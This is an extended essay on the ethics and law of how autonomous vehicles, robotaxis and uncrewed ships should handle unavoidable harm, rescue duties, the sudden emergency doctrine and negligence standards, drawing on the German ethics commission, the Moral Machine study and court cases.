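A driver has a duty not to cause harm, for example by running into a pedestrian. When harm is already under way and the driver is part of it, the driver has a duty to reduce it, for example by braking hard even though a collision is certain. Uber's software in the Tempe crash fell short of this second duty because it would brake hard only if that prevented the collision entirely. A driver who comes across a crash they had no part in may also have a duty to aid the injured.

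Most people regard the duty not to harm as the strictest. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot distinguished negative duties, such as not injuring people, from positive duties, such as helping them. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) recalls the familiar example of a doctor who could save five patients by taking the organs of one healthy person who came in for a check-up, but would be wrong to do so. One reason the duty not to harm is stricter is that a person can avoid harming anyone by holding back, but cannot help everyone. Another is that an unlimited duty to help would give strangers a claim on a person's time, money and perhaps organs.

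The American philosopher James Rachels argued in 1975 that killing is not in itself worse than letting someone die. In his story, two men each stand to inherit if a young cousin dies. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other comes in to do the same, finds that the boy has slipped and is drowning, and watches him die. The second man seems just as bad as the first. Those who think killing is worse reply that the story is a special case, because both men want the boy dead and rescuing him would require no sacrifice.

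The distinction between harming and failing to help is weaker for machines in one respect. A driver who freezes and hits someone has failed to act, but a manufacturer that programs a car to hold its course has made as deliberate a choice as one that programs it to swerve. Helping also delays a robotaxi and costs its operator money, whereas a person who helps may risk their own safety. The duty not to harm should still come first for vehicles, because a company that sends a two-tonne car down a street exposes people on the pavement to a danger they never agreed to.

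### Germany's rules for unavoidable harm

Germany's transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) with 14 members, including lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its 20 rules start with prevention. The commission said manufacturers should use every available means, from better brakes to limits on where a car drives, to keep dilemmas from arising.

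Under the commission's rule, if harm is unavoidable, the software must accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury to people. The commission knew this rule was crude, since property damage could cause an oil spill from a road tanker or a blackout across a city. It adopted the rule anyway because the rule is technically feasible and should work in most cases.

The commission thought that no program could settle a choice between one human life and another in advance. A human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully in Germany but is not necessarily culpable, because a court can consider the circumstances afterwards. The commission said that software must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, or offset victims against one another. It also said that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't.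 However, it accepted that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable."

That last sentence seems to contradict the ban on offsetting victims. The commission responds with a comparison to vaccination, which may harm a few people but lowers everyone's risk beforehand, when nobody knows who those few will be. Programming that reduces the number of victims could be acceptable for the same reason, if it lowers the risk to every road user equally.

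An invented example shows why that condition matters. A city of one million people has ten crashes a year in which a car must hit either five people or one, and everyone it hits dies. If cars always hit the five, 50 people die each year, and the average resident's risk is 1 in 20,000. If cars always hit the one, ten people die, and the average risk falls to 1 in 100,000. Everyone is safer under the second policy if all residents have the same chance of being among the five and the same chance of being the one. But if half the residents only ride in cars, half only walk, and the five are always passengers and the one always a walker, the second policy raises the walkers' risk from zero to 1 in 50,000. It still saves 40 lives a year, but the vaccination argument no longer supports it.

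The commission also considered a car on a hillside road that detects children playing ahead and could save them only by driving off a cliff. It held that nobody may require the person inside to die for others. Its members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and the car can save only some of them, and the commission recommended further study.

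The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), Germany's road traffic act as amended up to May 2026, requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If every option would harm some legally protected interest, the system must give the highest priority to protecting human life. If every option would endanger someone's life, it must not weigh the lives by personal characteristics.

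The clause leaves out the commission's rules on offsetting victims and on people who are not involved. One manufacturer could therefore argue that "reducing harm" means sparing the larger group, and another that the constitution forbids this. The ban on personal features can also conflict with reducing harm. At the same impact speed, an 80-year-old is more likely to die than a 30-year-old, so a planner that minimises expected harm and takes age into account would steer towards the younger person. The clause appears to rule this out, which is sensible because a car can't judge age reliably in a split second. It is less clear whether a cycle helmet counts as a personal feature. A planner that took helmets into account would put cyclists who wear them at greater risk.

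### Forty million answers from the public

In June 2016, researchers launched a website called the Moral Machine to find out whom the public thought a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Visitors saw pictures of each accident and chose whether the car should stay on course or swerve. Either choice killed one group of characters and spared another. Each session had 13 dilemmas, 12 of them drawn from about 26 million possible combinations. The combinations varied nine factors, including the characters' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally.

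*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Averaged over the other factors, they were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers, and moderately preferred to spare people crossing legally over jaywalkers.

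The countries fell into three clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. Visitors from countries with greater economic inequality had a stronger preference for sparing high-status characters.

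Survey respondents' preference for sparing the young conflicts with Germany's ban on weighing people by age. Awad and colleagues don't argue that governments should follow the survey, but they think governments should know its results. If citizens reject the rules, they may refuse to use the cars, and any lives the cars could have saved would be lost. A government that gives children no special status should also expect a backlash when a car sacrifices a child.

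There are strong objections to taking rules from these answers. The researchers acknowledge that visitors chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries, and that the scenarios were unrealistic because every character's identity and fate was certain. The philosopher John Harris argues that decisions about life and death should come from careful legal and moral deliberation, not from gut reactions to cartoons. Visitors also had no way to answer that the car should choose at random. They favoured children, but they also favoured executives over homeless people, a preference hardly anyone would want in a traffic law. A government can use the survey to anticipate what will anger the public, but a majority's preference doesn't justify killing a particular person.

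### Passing a cyclist while a lorry approaches

Many researchers doubt that crash dilemmas are the right model. Their arguments are easier to judge against an ordinary case. A car is about to pass a cyclist on a two-lane road while a lorry comes the other way. If the car passes now, all three will be side by side, and it will have 2.5 metres of free road to divide between the cyclist's side and the lorry's. It can also wait until the lorry has gone. The injury figures in this example are invented.

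| Choice | Serious injuries to cyclists per million passes | Serious injuries to people in the car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave 1 m for the cyclist and 1.5 m for the lorry | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Leave 1.5 m for the cyclist and 1 m for the lorry | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Leave 2 m for the cyclist and 0.5 m for the lorry | 0.3 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Wait for the lorry to pass | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Goodall's risk management approach fits this case best. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), he points out that even simple manoeuvres require a vehicle to determine whether the risk to itself and others is acceptable. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020), he proposes risk management as an alternative to the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Here nobody is likely to be hurt on any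 single pass, but every position the vehicle could take puts both the cyclist and the passengers at some risk.

A planner that considers only its own car would choose the top row, which is the safest of the three ways of passing for the people in the car and the most dangerous for the cyclist. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) says that recent planning methods minimise risk from the car's own perspective and so may increase it for others. The paper proposes minimising the collective risk instead, which in this table means leaving 1.5 metres or, better, waiting. It finds that this doesn't always make a car slower, because the car can drive assertively when others perceive little risk from it.

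Nyholm and Jilles Smids made two objections to the trolley comparison in 2016. The first is that the outcomes in a trolley case are certain, whereas a car has to deal with probabilities. This objection is strong, because a cyclist may wobble or a lorry may drift. The second is that trolley cases leave out moral and legal responsibility, which is unavoidable after a real crash. The philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm extend this second point by arguing that someone whose recklessness created the danger may be liable to bear more of the risk.

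Responsibility for the danger is a poor guide to steering, though it matters a great deal when a court decides who pays. If a lorry driver is looking at a phone and drifts over the centre line, fairness might favour moving towards the lorry. But the lorry driver sits high up in a heavy cab and would probably walk away from a collision, while the car's innocent passengers would not. Software is also unlikely to establish who is at fault within a second.

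Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher who worked with engineers at Stanford, argues in Smithsonian magazine's *The Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day* that everyday situations matter more than crash dilemmas because engineers' decisions apply to every car. A fleet that passes cyclists 100,000 times a week would seriously injure about 23 people a year if its cars left 1 metre of space, ten if they left 1.5 metres, and one if they waited, an option that the crash dilemma leaves out. If each wait takes six seconds, the fleet loses 167 hours a week. Compared with leaving 1.5 metres, waiting adds about 930 hours of delay for each serious injury it prevents. At $20 an hour, that delay costs about $19,000, which is low by the usual standards of road safety.

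Rebecca Davnall's *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* goes further and argues that a car should respond to all such dilemmas by making its best emergency stop. Braking reliably reduces the speed of the impact, while a swerve may put the car out of control or into someone else. This is a good default when there are people on both sides, but it is too strong as a general rule. If the obstacle in the earlier wet-road, brake-or-swerve example were 22 metres ahead instead of 20, the car would still hit it at about 14 km/h if it braked but would have just enough room to swerve clear, so it should swerve if the next lane is empty.

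Geoff Keeling offers the best defence of dilemmas, comparing them to the ideal gas law in physics, which no real gas obeys exactly but which isolates what matters. A dilemma whose outcomes are certain can isolate the question of whether a cyclist's life and a passenger's life count equally, which can't be worked out from the table. If they do count equally, 1.5 metres is the best passing distance. If the cyclist's life counts ten times as much, 2 metres is the best of the three distances, with a weighted total of 8 against 11 and 40.5 for the others. Dilemmas can therefore help people choose the weights, but engineers still have to measure the probabilities.

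In an emergency its designers did not specify, the car may have no usable estimate of how likely each outcome is, so it needs a response that is reasonable under most assumptions. Slowing down usually reduces the danger to everybody, and staying off the pavement protects people who have no reason to expect a car there.

### Passengers, pedestrians and the total

At the Paris motor show in 2016, a Mercedes representative said that the company's self-driving cars would always prioritise their owners, Nyholm reports. This policy can be defended on the grounds that the passengers have entrusted themselves to the car, and that its attempts to protect them are more likely to succeed because their exact location is known. But pedestrians lack the passengers' seatbelts, airbags and steel shell, don't share the benefit of the trip, and did not consent to the risk.

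Public opinion on whom a car should protect is inconsistent. The Moral Machine team found that people wanted their own car to protect the person inside it and other people's cars to minimise overall harm. If every buyer could choose, most cars would probably put their occupants first, which is not what people want from other people's cars.

The German commission took a middle position, holding that protecting oneself doesn't automatically rank below protecting others, but that people involved in the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who aren't. Under this rule, a car may not mount an occupied pavement to save its passengers from a lorry. It is harder to say who counts as uninvolved when everyone is on the road. A cyclist takes part in traffic but adds little danger to it, and a robotaxi passenger chose to travel but doesn't decide how the car manoeuvres.

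The same problem exists for whole fleets. Berkey (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, cites 11 works that predict autonomous vehicles will significantly reduce road injuries and deaths. A lower total can still leave some people worse off. For example, if human drivers in a country killed 800 car occupants and 200 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would kill 200 occupants and 300 pedestrians, switching to driverless cars would halve total deaths but increase pedestrian deaths by 50%.

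Koopman and Widen object to calling a vehicle safe just because the total harm is acceptable. They treat that as only one of the constraints a vehicle has to meet, and it does not excuse moving risk onto vulnerable road users. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) similarly criticises the view that any death toll below the current 40,000 or so a year on US roads is good enough.

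Rejecting these cars would mean 500 more deaths a year, which is a serious reason to accept the lower total. If everyone walked and rode equally often, accepting them would also meet the commission's condition, because each person's overall risk would fall by half. But children, people who can't afford the fares and others who mostly walk would face more risk. Regulators also rarely have to accept or reject a design as it stands. If the manufacturer made the cars slow down more around pedestrians, they might kill 220 occupants and 150 pedestrians, which would be better for both groups than human driving. Regulators should therefore compare each group's risk with its present level and demand a very good reason for any increase. So far, no such increase has been observed for pedestrians, and Waymo's comparisons published in 2025 found large reductions in injury crashes involving pedestrians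 and cyclists.

Deciding how finely to divide the groups is also a problem, because almost any change makes somebody slightly worse off. Better technology won't remove the need to decide who bears the remaining risk. Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* argues that the risk is unlikely to fall to zero for every road user, so avoiding accidents can't be the only guiding principle.

Emergencies can also shift risk to people who do not appear in crash statistics, such as a patient several streets away whose ambulance is stuck behind a stopped robotaxi.

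### The duty to stop and help

A driver involved in a crash generally has to stop and help, whoever was at fault. California's Vehicle Code requires the driver to give injured people reasonable assistance, which includes taking them to hospital or arranging transport if they clearly need treatment or ask for it. In Germany, anyone involved in an accident must stop, secure the scene against traffic and help the injured.

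These rules assume that a person is present. When a driverless car enters a minimal risk condition, Germany's road traffic act requires the car's technical supervisor to contact the people inside immediately and take the measures needed for traffic safety. The clause doesn't mention an injured person outside the car, even though a cyclist hit by an empty car would be the one who needs the call.

Some countries also require people to help in emergencies they had no part in. Under section 323c of the German Criminal Code, someone who fails to give necessary help in an accident or emergency can face up to a year in prison, if helping was reasonable and involved no considerable danger to themselves. Under article 223-6 of the French Penal Code, anyone who deliberately fails to help a person in peril can face up to five years in prison and a fine of €75,000, if they could have helped without risk,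 either by acting or by calling for help.

Most common-law jurisdictions, including England and most US states, impose no general duty to rescue. A stranger may legally watch a child drown in a shallow pool. The main exceptions are for people who created the danger, have already begun a rescue, or have a special relationship with the victim, such as a parent with a child or a carrier with its passengers. Vermont is one of the few US states with a general duty, and the maximum fine for violating it is $100.

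Common-law lawyers have traditionally defended this position by appealing to personal freedom, since a duty to help forces people to act for strangers. This defence is weak for a robotaxi, which has no plans of its own to interrupt. Its passengers do, but saving a life matters more than a minute's delay. A better objection is that criminals could fake an emergency to stop a car and rob the people inside. That risk justifies calling for help before stopping, especially at night, but it doesn't justify doing nothing.

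Duty-to-rescue laws punish people who know about a danger and ignore it. If a robotaxi passes a person lying beside the road at 3 a.m. and no employee sees the pictures, nobody has knowingly refused to help. A remote agent who did see them would probably have a duty to help under German or French law. This gives companies a perverse incentive to show employees less, since doing so could reduce the employees' legal exposure.

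Lawmakers could instead require the car to alert a human agent when it detects somebody who may be in danger. Many alerts would be false, but much less disruptive than the false alarms that make cars brake. If Waymo's fleet detected one person lying near the road every 1,000 miles, its 4 million miles a week would produce 4,000 alerts. An agent who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 33 hours a week, less than one full-time job. If only one person in 100 was in real danger, the fleet would still find 40 people a week who needed help.

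### Stay, shield, call or carry

A car has no hands, so it can't stop bleeding or give chest compressions, but it can do other things that help.

| Action | What the car does | How it could make things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | Remains still with its hazard lights on until a person confirms that it may move | It blocks the ambulance |
| Shield | Stops between the casualty and approaching traffic | Another vehicle pushes it into the casualty or injures its passengers |
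| Call | Sends its location and pictures to staff, who contact the emergency services | Careless reports take up dispatchers' time |
| Carry | Takes the casualty to hospital | Moving the casualty aggravates an injury, or their condition worsens on the way |

Staying put matters most after a collision, as the Cruise crash showed, and it requires no diagnosis. Calling for help is nearly as simple while the network works. Because both are so easy, there is a strong case for requiring them whenever a car has been in a crash that may have injured someone.

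Shielding a casualty with a parked robotaxi needs more care, because a collision could push the robotaxi into them. If a car of the same weight hits it at 50 km/h and all the wheels lock, the two would slide together for about 3.5 metres on a dry road, so the robotaxi should stop well short of the casualty. A 20-tonne lorry at the same speed would push it more than 11 metres. An empty robotaxi could reasonably shield someone this way on a city street, but one carrying passengers would be using them as part of the barrier. Without their consent, that would be unacceptable under both the German commission's view of self-sacrifice and ordinary morality.

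Taking a casualty to hospital in a robotaxi is rarely the best choice, because an ambulance brings treatment as well as transport. But in the San Francisco blackout one ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and in an earthquake many might not come at all. If bystanders can lift the casualty into the car and an emergency dispatcher agrees, a ten-minute drive may be better than waiting. The company would have to prepare by letting staff redirect an occupied car and open an empty one for someone who hasn't booked it.

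### Rescue by a ship with no crew

The duty to aid strangers is much stronger at sea, where no other help may arrive for hours. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to make shipmasters help anyone they find in danger of being lost, if they can do so without serious danger to the ship, crew or passengers. Under the Safety of Life at Sea convention, a master who learns of people in distress and is in a position to help must go to them with all speed. A master who can't go, or considers it unreasonable or unnecessary, must record the reason in the ship's log.

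The IMO's 2026 code requires every autonomous cargo ship to have a human master, who may be on shore, so a person can still hold the duty to help people in distress at sea. Danger to the crew is one accepted reason for not attempting a rescue. A master may refuse to take 20 sailors into a storm, but that reason does not apply if nobody is on board, because the storm then threatens only property.

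The ship could relay the distress call, light up the scene, guide rescuers and shelter a small boat from the wind and waves. It could also drop life rafts if it carried any that worked without a crew. Arriving early can matter even if the ship can do nothing else. A ship 12 nautical miles away would arrive in an hour at 12 knots, while a lifeboat 60 nautical miles away would take almost two and a half hours at 25 knots. But the ship could not lift an exhausted swimmer over its side, and a large hull manoeuvring among people in the water could kill them.

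These conventions require only the help that a ship is able to give, so its designers partly determine how much help it must give. An owner who leaves out the ladders, rafts and loudspeakers saves money and also gives the master a truthful reason not to help. A company that builds a robotaxi without an outside speaker or a way to alert staff to an injured person gets the same saving and the same excuse. Regulators could prevent this by requiring a minimum set of rescue equipment, as they already do for ships with crews.

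## What does the law expect of a person in a sudden emergency?

In most accident claims, a driver who injures someone has to pay only if the injured person shows that the driver was negligent, meaning less careful than the law requires. An emergency matters because it changes what a careful person could have done.

### Negligence and the reasonable person

A negligence claim requires a duty owed to the injured person, a breach of that duty, damage, and a causal link between the breach and the damage. Judge Kelly lists these four elements in *Schlicker v Kanicki* (2025), a Michigan case about a driver who killed a pedestrian. A driver's duty is rarely in doubt, so most disputes are about breach and causation.

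Suppose a driver is reading a text message at 50 km/h when a child runs into the road five metres ahead. Reading the message is a breach of the driver's duty of care. But the car covers five metres in less than 0.4 seconds, which is too little time for even an attentive driver to brake. The breach therefore didn't cause the injury, and the claim fails. If the child had run out 40 metres ahead, an attentive driver could have stopped, and the claim would probably succeed.

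To decide whether there was a breach, a court compares the driver with a "reasonable person", an imaginary person of ordinary care in the same circumstances. It makes some allowances, such as comparing a child with others of the same age, but it ignores most personal weaknesses. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), an English learner driver lost control during a lesson and hit a lamp-post, injuring her instructor. The Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a qualified driver, even though the instructor knew she was a beginner.

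One reason for the single standard was that it "eliminates the personal equation", in the words of Hong Kong Polytechnic University's account of the case, so courts don't have to work out how much care each driver was capable of. Another was insurance. Lord Denning acknowledged that the learner was not morally at fault, but thought the insurance fund could bear the loss better than the injured man could. The rule is harsh on beginners, but a beginner can injure a pedestrian as badly as any other driver can, and the pedestrian can't choose who is driving.

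### No time to deliberate

Under the sudden emergency doctrine, courts judge a person's conduct in an unexpected emergency by what a reasonable person would do in that emergency. In *Moran v. Atha Trucking, Inc* (1997), Justice Maynard traces the doctrine to *Jones v. Boyce*, an English case of 1816. A passenger had jumped from a negligently driven coach and injured himself. The judge told the jury that the passenger could recover damages if the coach owner's misconduct had forced him to choose between a dangerous leap and staying on the coach in certain peril, but not if he had rashly imagined the danger.

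At that time, a claimant whose own carelessness had contributed even slightly to an accident could recover no damages, so the doctrine protected injured people who had made a poor choice under pressure. Defendants later used it too. Most American states now reduce damages in proportion to the claimant's fault, so claimants need the doctrine less.

The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, treats the need for a rapid decision as one factor in judging whether someone's choice was reasonable. Its reasoning is that a person with no time to think can't accurately predict the result of each option, so a choice can turn out badly without having been careless. The law still compares the person's choice with what a reasonable person would do, but assumes the reasonable person has equally little time to decide.

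In *Myhaver v. Knutson* (1997), Justice Feldman adopts three conditions from a Pennsylvania court as a guide to when the sudden emergency doctrine applies. The person must not have been negligent beforehand, the emergency must have come suddenly and without warning, and the reaction must have been spontaneous. The danger must also be real, or reasonably seem real, and the reaction must still be reasonable.

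In that case, Elmo Knutson was driving in Phoenix, Arizona, when a car left a shopping centre and came towards him in his own lane. He accelerated and swerved left across a double yellow line, where he hit Bruce Myhaver's pickup and seriously injured him. The driver who had created the danger settled with Myhaver. The jury found Knutson not liable, and Arizona's Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Without the emergency, crossing the line into oncoming traffic would almost automatically have been negligent.

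A New York court went further in 1941, holding that a taxi driver was not negligent when he jumped out of his running taxi with an armed robber inside. The robber, who was fleeing his victim, had got into the taxi and demanded that the driver take him away, according to Casebriefs' *Cordas v. Peerless Transp. Co*. After the driver jumped out, the taxi rolled onto the pavement and hit a mother and her two children. The court reasoned that the law doesn't expect ordinary people to be heroic at gunpoint.

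*Cordas* is harder to accept than *Myhaver* because the taxi driver escaped danger by jumping out of a moving car, leaving nobody to steer it. Both decisions, however, leave an innocent person without compensation from the driver whose car hit them. Under the doctrine, the test is whether the driver behaved reasonably, and a driver can meet it even if a stranger is hurt as a result.

English judges use the phrase "agony of the moment" for decisions made in an emergency. A 2007 High Court judgment applies it to injured claimants, whose conduct doesn't count against them if it was reasonable at that moment. Drivers get similar treatment. *Emergency stops and evasive manoeuvres* (Welsher and Archer, 2023) describes a bus driver who steered towards the central reservation and braked hard when a red vehicle cut in front of him. The braking threw a passenger forward, and another passenger fell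 on her. In 2014 the Court of Appeal accepted that, with hindsight, the driver might have acted differently, but it refused to judge him "by too critical a standard".

### Emergencies that don't count

The doctrine doesn't protect people who negligently created the emergency, and it doesn't cover emergencies that a driver should expect. A driver who knows the brakes are defective can't use their failure as an excuse. A driver who sees a child on the kerb may have to anticipate that the child will run out.

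Two Michigan decisions from December 2025 show how much the second limit depends on the facts. In *Schlicker*, a man in dark clothing was crossing an unlit stretch of road on New Year's Eve, away from any crosswalk. The driver said he didn't see the man until the collision, but two witnesses across the road had watched the man for 10 to 30 seconds. The trial judge ruled for the driver without a jury. The appeal court reversed because a jury could find that the man had been in clear view. Judge Kelly dissented, pointing out that what the witnesses saw doesn't establish what the driver could see.

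Three days later, another panel of the same court held that no reasonable jury could find a lorry driver negligent for hitting a nearly stationary car in the middle lane of a dark motorway. The car's brake lights came on only when the lorry had almost reached it, and video supported the driver's account, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *Alejo v. Singh* (2025). Both drivers said they hadn't expected what they met in the dark, but only the lorry driver had evidence that settled what he could have seen.

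The same limits apply when the driver has a medical emergency. In *Mansfield and Another v Weetabix Limited and Another* (1997), a lorry missed a bend and crashed into a shop. The driver didn't know he had a tumour that lowered his blood sugar and deprived his brain of glucose. The English Court of Appeal compared him with a competent driver who was unaware of such a condition, and found no negligence. The judge in an earlier stroke case, *Roberts v Ramsbottom* (1980), had been stricter, holding that a driver who kept even partial control remained liable.

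By contrast, a Michigan court left to a jury the case of a driver who had felt ill for some time, kept driving and then blacked out. In England, a diabetic who drove although he expected an attack was guilty of dangerous driving (*Regina v Marison*, 1996). Whether the driver had warning also helps to reconcile *Mansfield* with *Nettleship*. A learner knows she is a learner and can choose a quiet road, whereas the lorry driver in *Mansfield* had no reason not to drive.

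### Should judges give juries a separate instruction?

In the United States, juries decide many negligence cases after the judge instructs them on the law. Some states have stopped giving juries a separate instruction on sudden emergencies. Mississippi stopped in 1980, and the Supreme Court of Arkansas abolished its instruction in *Wiles v. Webb* (1997), calling it "inherently confusing".

Colorado followed in Justice Rice's opinion in *Bedor v. Johnson* (2013). Michael Johnson had hit a patch of ice and slid into an oncoming car. He knew that ice sometimes formed there, and the evidence conflicted on whether he had been speeding or drunk. The trial judge told the jury that a person in a sudden emergency through no fault of their own is not negligent if they act with reasonable care, and the jury cleared Johnson.

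The Supreme Court of Colorado ordered a new trial. It worried that jurors might take the instruction as the judge's finding that there had been an emergency and that Johnson hadn't caused it. They might then consider only what he did on the ice and ignore how fast he had approached it. The instruction also didn't define "sudden emergency". Since the jury had already heard the general rule on reasonable care, a second rule for emergencies could suggest that a lower standard applied.

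Courts have sometimes encouraged the mistaken view that an emergency lowers the standard of care. West Virginia's highest court described the standard in an emergency as "reduced" before rejecting that description in Maynard. Pennsylvania's highest court wrote in 1999 that a driver in an emergency need show only an honest exercise of judgment. That standard actually is lower, because an honest judgment can still be careless.

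There is a reasonable case for keeping the instruction. Justice Eid, one of two Colorado justices who dissented in *Bedor*, argued that the instruction merely repeats the ordinary standard, and that the jury was unlikely to forget Johnson's speed and drinking because they had taken up most of a three-day trial. A dissenting judge in Arkansas thought that abolition underestimated jurors' intelligence, according to Cetient's *Wiles v. Webb*. The instruction can also protect drivers from hindsight, since jurors who have spent three days studying two seconds of driving may forget how little time the driver had.

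The critics have the better argument, because a defence lawyer can make the point about hindsight without an instruction from the judge. Several of the states that dropped the instruction expressly allow this, so a careful driver loses little without it. As a compromise, Arizona and West Virginia kept the instruction for rare cases but require judges to explain that the emergency is only one factor. Pennsylvania also kept the doctrine, but its judges should no longer call it a "defense" (Haas, 2021, *Pennsylvania Supreme Court Holds Sudden Emergency Doctrine No Longer a Defense*).

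### What training changes

Courts compare a defendant with a reasonable person in the same job, so a surgeon has to show the skill of a competent surgeon. A junior doctor has to meet the standard of the post he or she fills. The English Court of Appeal established that rule in *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), the medical counterpart of *Nettleship*. Lord Justice Mustill, one of the judges, added that courts should make full allowance for emergencies in which a doctor has to do too many things at once.

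The law expects more of people trained for emergencies because they are less surprised by them and need less time to think. A passer-by who sees someone's heart stop is surprised and doesn't know what to do. A doctor in an emergency department expects such cases and has practised the response, so she can't excuse forgetting a basic step by saying that it happened quickly. She can still make a reasonable mistake if the patient reacts in a way her training didn't cover. The standard for a family doctor who helps on a plane is in between. A court would compare her with other family doctors who have no equipment, not with a hospital specialist.

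The effect on professional drivers is less clear. The court in *Alejo* asked only whether the lorry driver had acted as a "reasonably prudent person". But a reasonable lorry driver knows how much distance a loaded lorry needs to stop, and a reasonable bus driver knows that hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor. A professional who ignored these facts would find it hard to use surprise as a defence.

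Emergency crews have more freedom on the road, but they still owe a duty of care. American states commonly let an ambulance with its siren on pass a red light if the driver looks out for other people's safety. In England, the estate of a woman killed in a collision with a police car on an emergency call sued the police for negligence, as Lord Justice Burnton recounts in a 2009 judgment.

English criminal law has changed twice since 2007 on whether a police driver's training matters. That year, a court allowed an appeal by an officer who had averaged 148 mph on a motorway and wanted his advanced training taken into account. In 2009, the Court of Appeal rejected that approach and held that a driver's special skill was irrelevant. Parliament changed the test in 2022, so courts now compare police drivers with a careful and competent officer who has had the same training. The new test lets trained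 officers drive in ways that would be dangerous for anyone else, but it also holds them to the level of their training.

### Stopping within the distance you can see

A driver's duty starts before the emergency. In Michigan, a driver must not go faster than a speed that allows the car to stop "within the assured, clear distance ahead", and breaking this rule is negligence in itself. Pennsylvania has a similar statute. If t is the driver's reaction time, a is the deceleration and d is the distance that the driver can see to be clear, the speed v must satisfy

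vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d.

The table gives the highest speed that meets this condition with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. It assumes a deceleration of 7 m/s² on a dry road and 1 m/s² on ice. The distances come from three court cases.

| Clear distance | Case | Highest speed, dry | Highest speed, ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 feet (9 m) | *Maselli v. Stephens* | 11 mph | 7 mph |
| 54 feet (16 m) | *Graham v. Check* | 18 mph | 10 mph |
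| 300 feet (91 m) | *Moran v. Atha Trucking* | 60 mph | 27 mph |

In *Maselli*, a Pennsylvania case from 1938, a driver going about 25 mph at night hit a woman at a junction. His headlights lit only about 30 feet of road, less than even an alert driver would have covered at that speed before starting to brake. He asked the judge to tell the jury that drivers need not anticipate unexpected acts by people outside their path. The judge refused, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the refusal. In *Moran*, a miner driving home in freezing rain saw two coal trucks apparently blocking the road about 300 feet ahead, panicked, braked and slid into one of them. The jury put all the blame on him.

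The clear-distance rule doesn't apply if the danger appears suddenly within the distance that had been clear and the driver had no reason to expect it. Someone who runs out from behind a hedge can cut the clear distance from 300 feet to 15, and no practical speed would prevent every such collision.

A driver following another vehicle must also leave room for that vehicle's emergencies. Commercial Motor's *Emergency Stop* (1957) reports a case in which a lorry braked hard for a dog and stopped within 35 feet. The lorry behind pulled out to avoid it and hit an oncoming car. The trial judge blamed the two lorry drivers equally, but the English Court of Appeal put the whole blame on the second because the first had acted as any reasonable driver would.

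In *Graham v. Check* (2020), Justice Wecht applied the duty to prepare to a driver who had a green light. Francis Graham was in a marked crosswalk in Pennsylvania before dawn when the traffic signal changed. A waiting car partly hid him from Larry Check, who accelerated past it in the next lane and hit Graham at up to 30 mph. Check said he first saw Graham from seven to ten feet away. Graham argued that Check had a clear view from at least 54 feet.

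Check replied that 54 feet would not have been enough, because a car at 20 to 25 mph covers about that distance before an alert driver starts to brake. That is roughly right, but a car that travels so far before braking should also enter the junction more slowly. Pennsylvania requires drivers to expect pedestrians at a junction whether or not they can see any. The court held that the judge should not have given the sudden emergency instruction and ordered a new trial.

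## Does the human standard of care carry over to a machine?

In *Graham v. Check*, the jury could compare Larry Check with a reasonable driver because Check was driving. If a robotaxi had hit Francis Graham, there would have been no driver to compare. Graham could have sued the manufacturer, but such claims usually allege that a product was defective, so the trial would have been about how engineers designed the software, even though the obvious complaint would have been that the car entered the junction too fast.

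### The computer driver

Widen and Koopman would let a court judge the robotaxi's driving much as it would judge Check's. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) sets out a draft statute built on a legal fiction called a "computer driver", which can be negligent even though it isn't a person. A computer driver is negligent if it fails to match or exceed the care expected of an attentive and unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. The manufacturer then pays, because it is the party that can make the driving safer. In *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023), Koopman stresses that the benchmark is a reasonable driver rather than an average one, since average crash figures include people who were drunk or looking at their phones.

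*A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2023) explains that a court would apply this test to each crash separately, so a fleet's good overall record would be no defence. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) makes the same point about people: saving 1,000 lives does not excuse one homicide. A company with a safer fleet would still benefit, because it would pay for fewer crashes. If human drivers would cause 100 negligent crashes a year at $100,000 each, and a robotaxi fleet causes ten, the company pays $1 million instead of $10 million.

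The main argument against relying on product liability is its cost. Suppose a robotaxi runs a red light and breaks a pedestrian's wrist. To prove a defect, the pedestrian may need experts to examine the software, sensors and training data. If the injury is worth $30,000 and the experts charge $100,000, no sensible lawyer will take the case. Under the computer-driver rule, the pedestrian mainly has to prove that the light was red. *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), prepared for a US House subcommittee, argues that product liability should remain available as a last resort.

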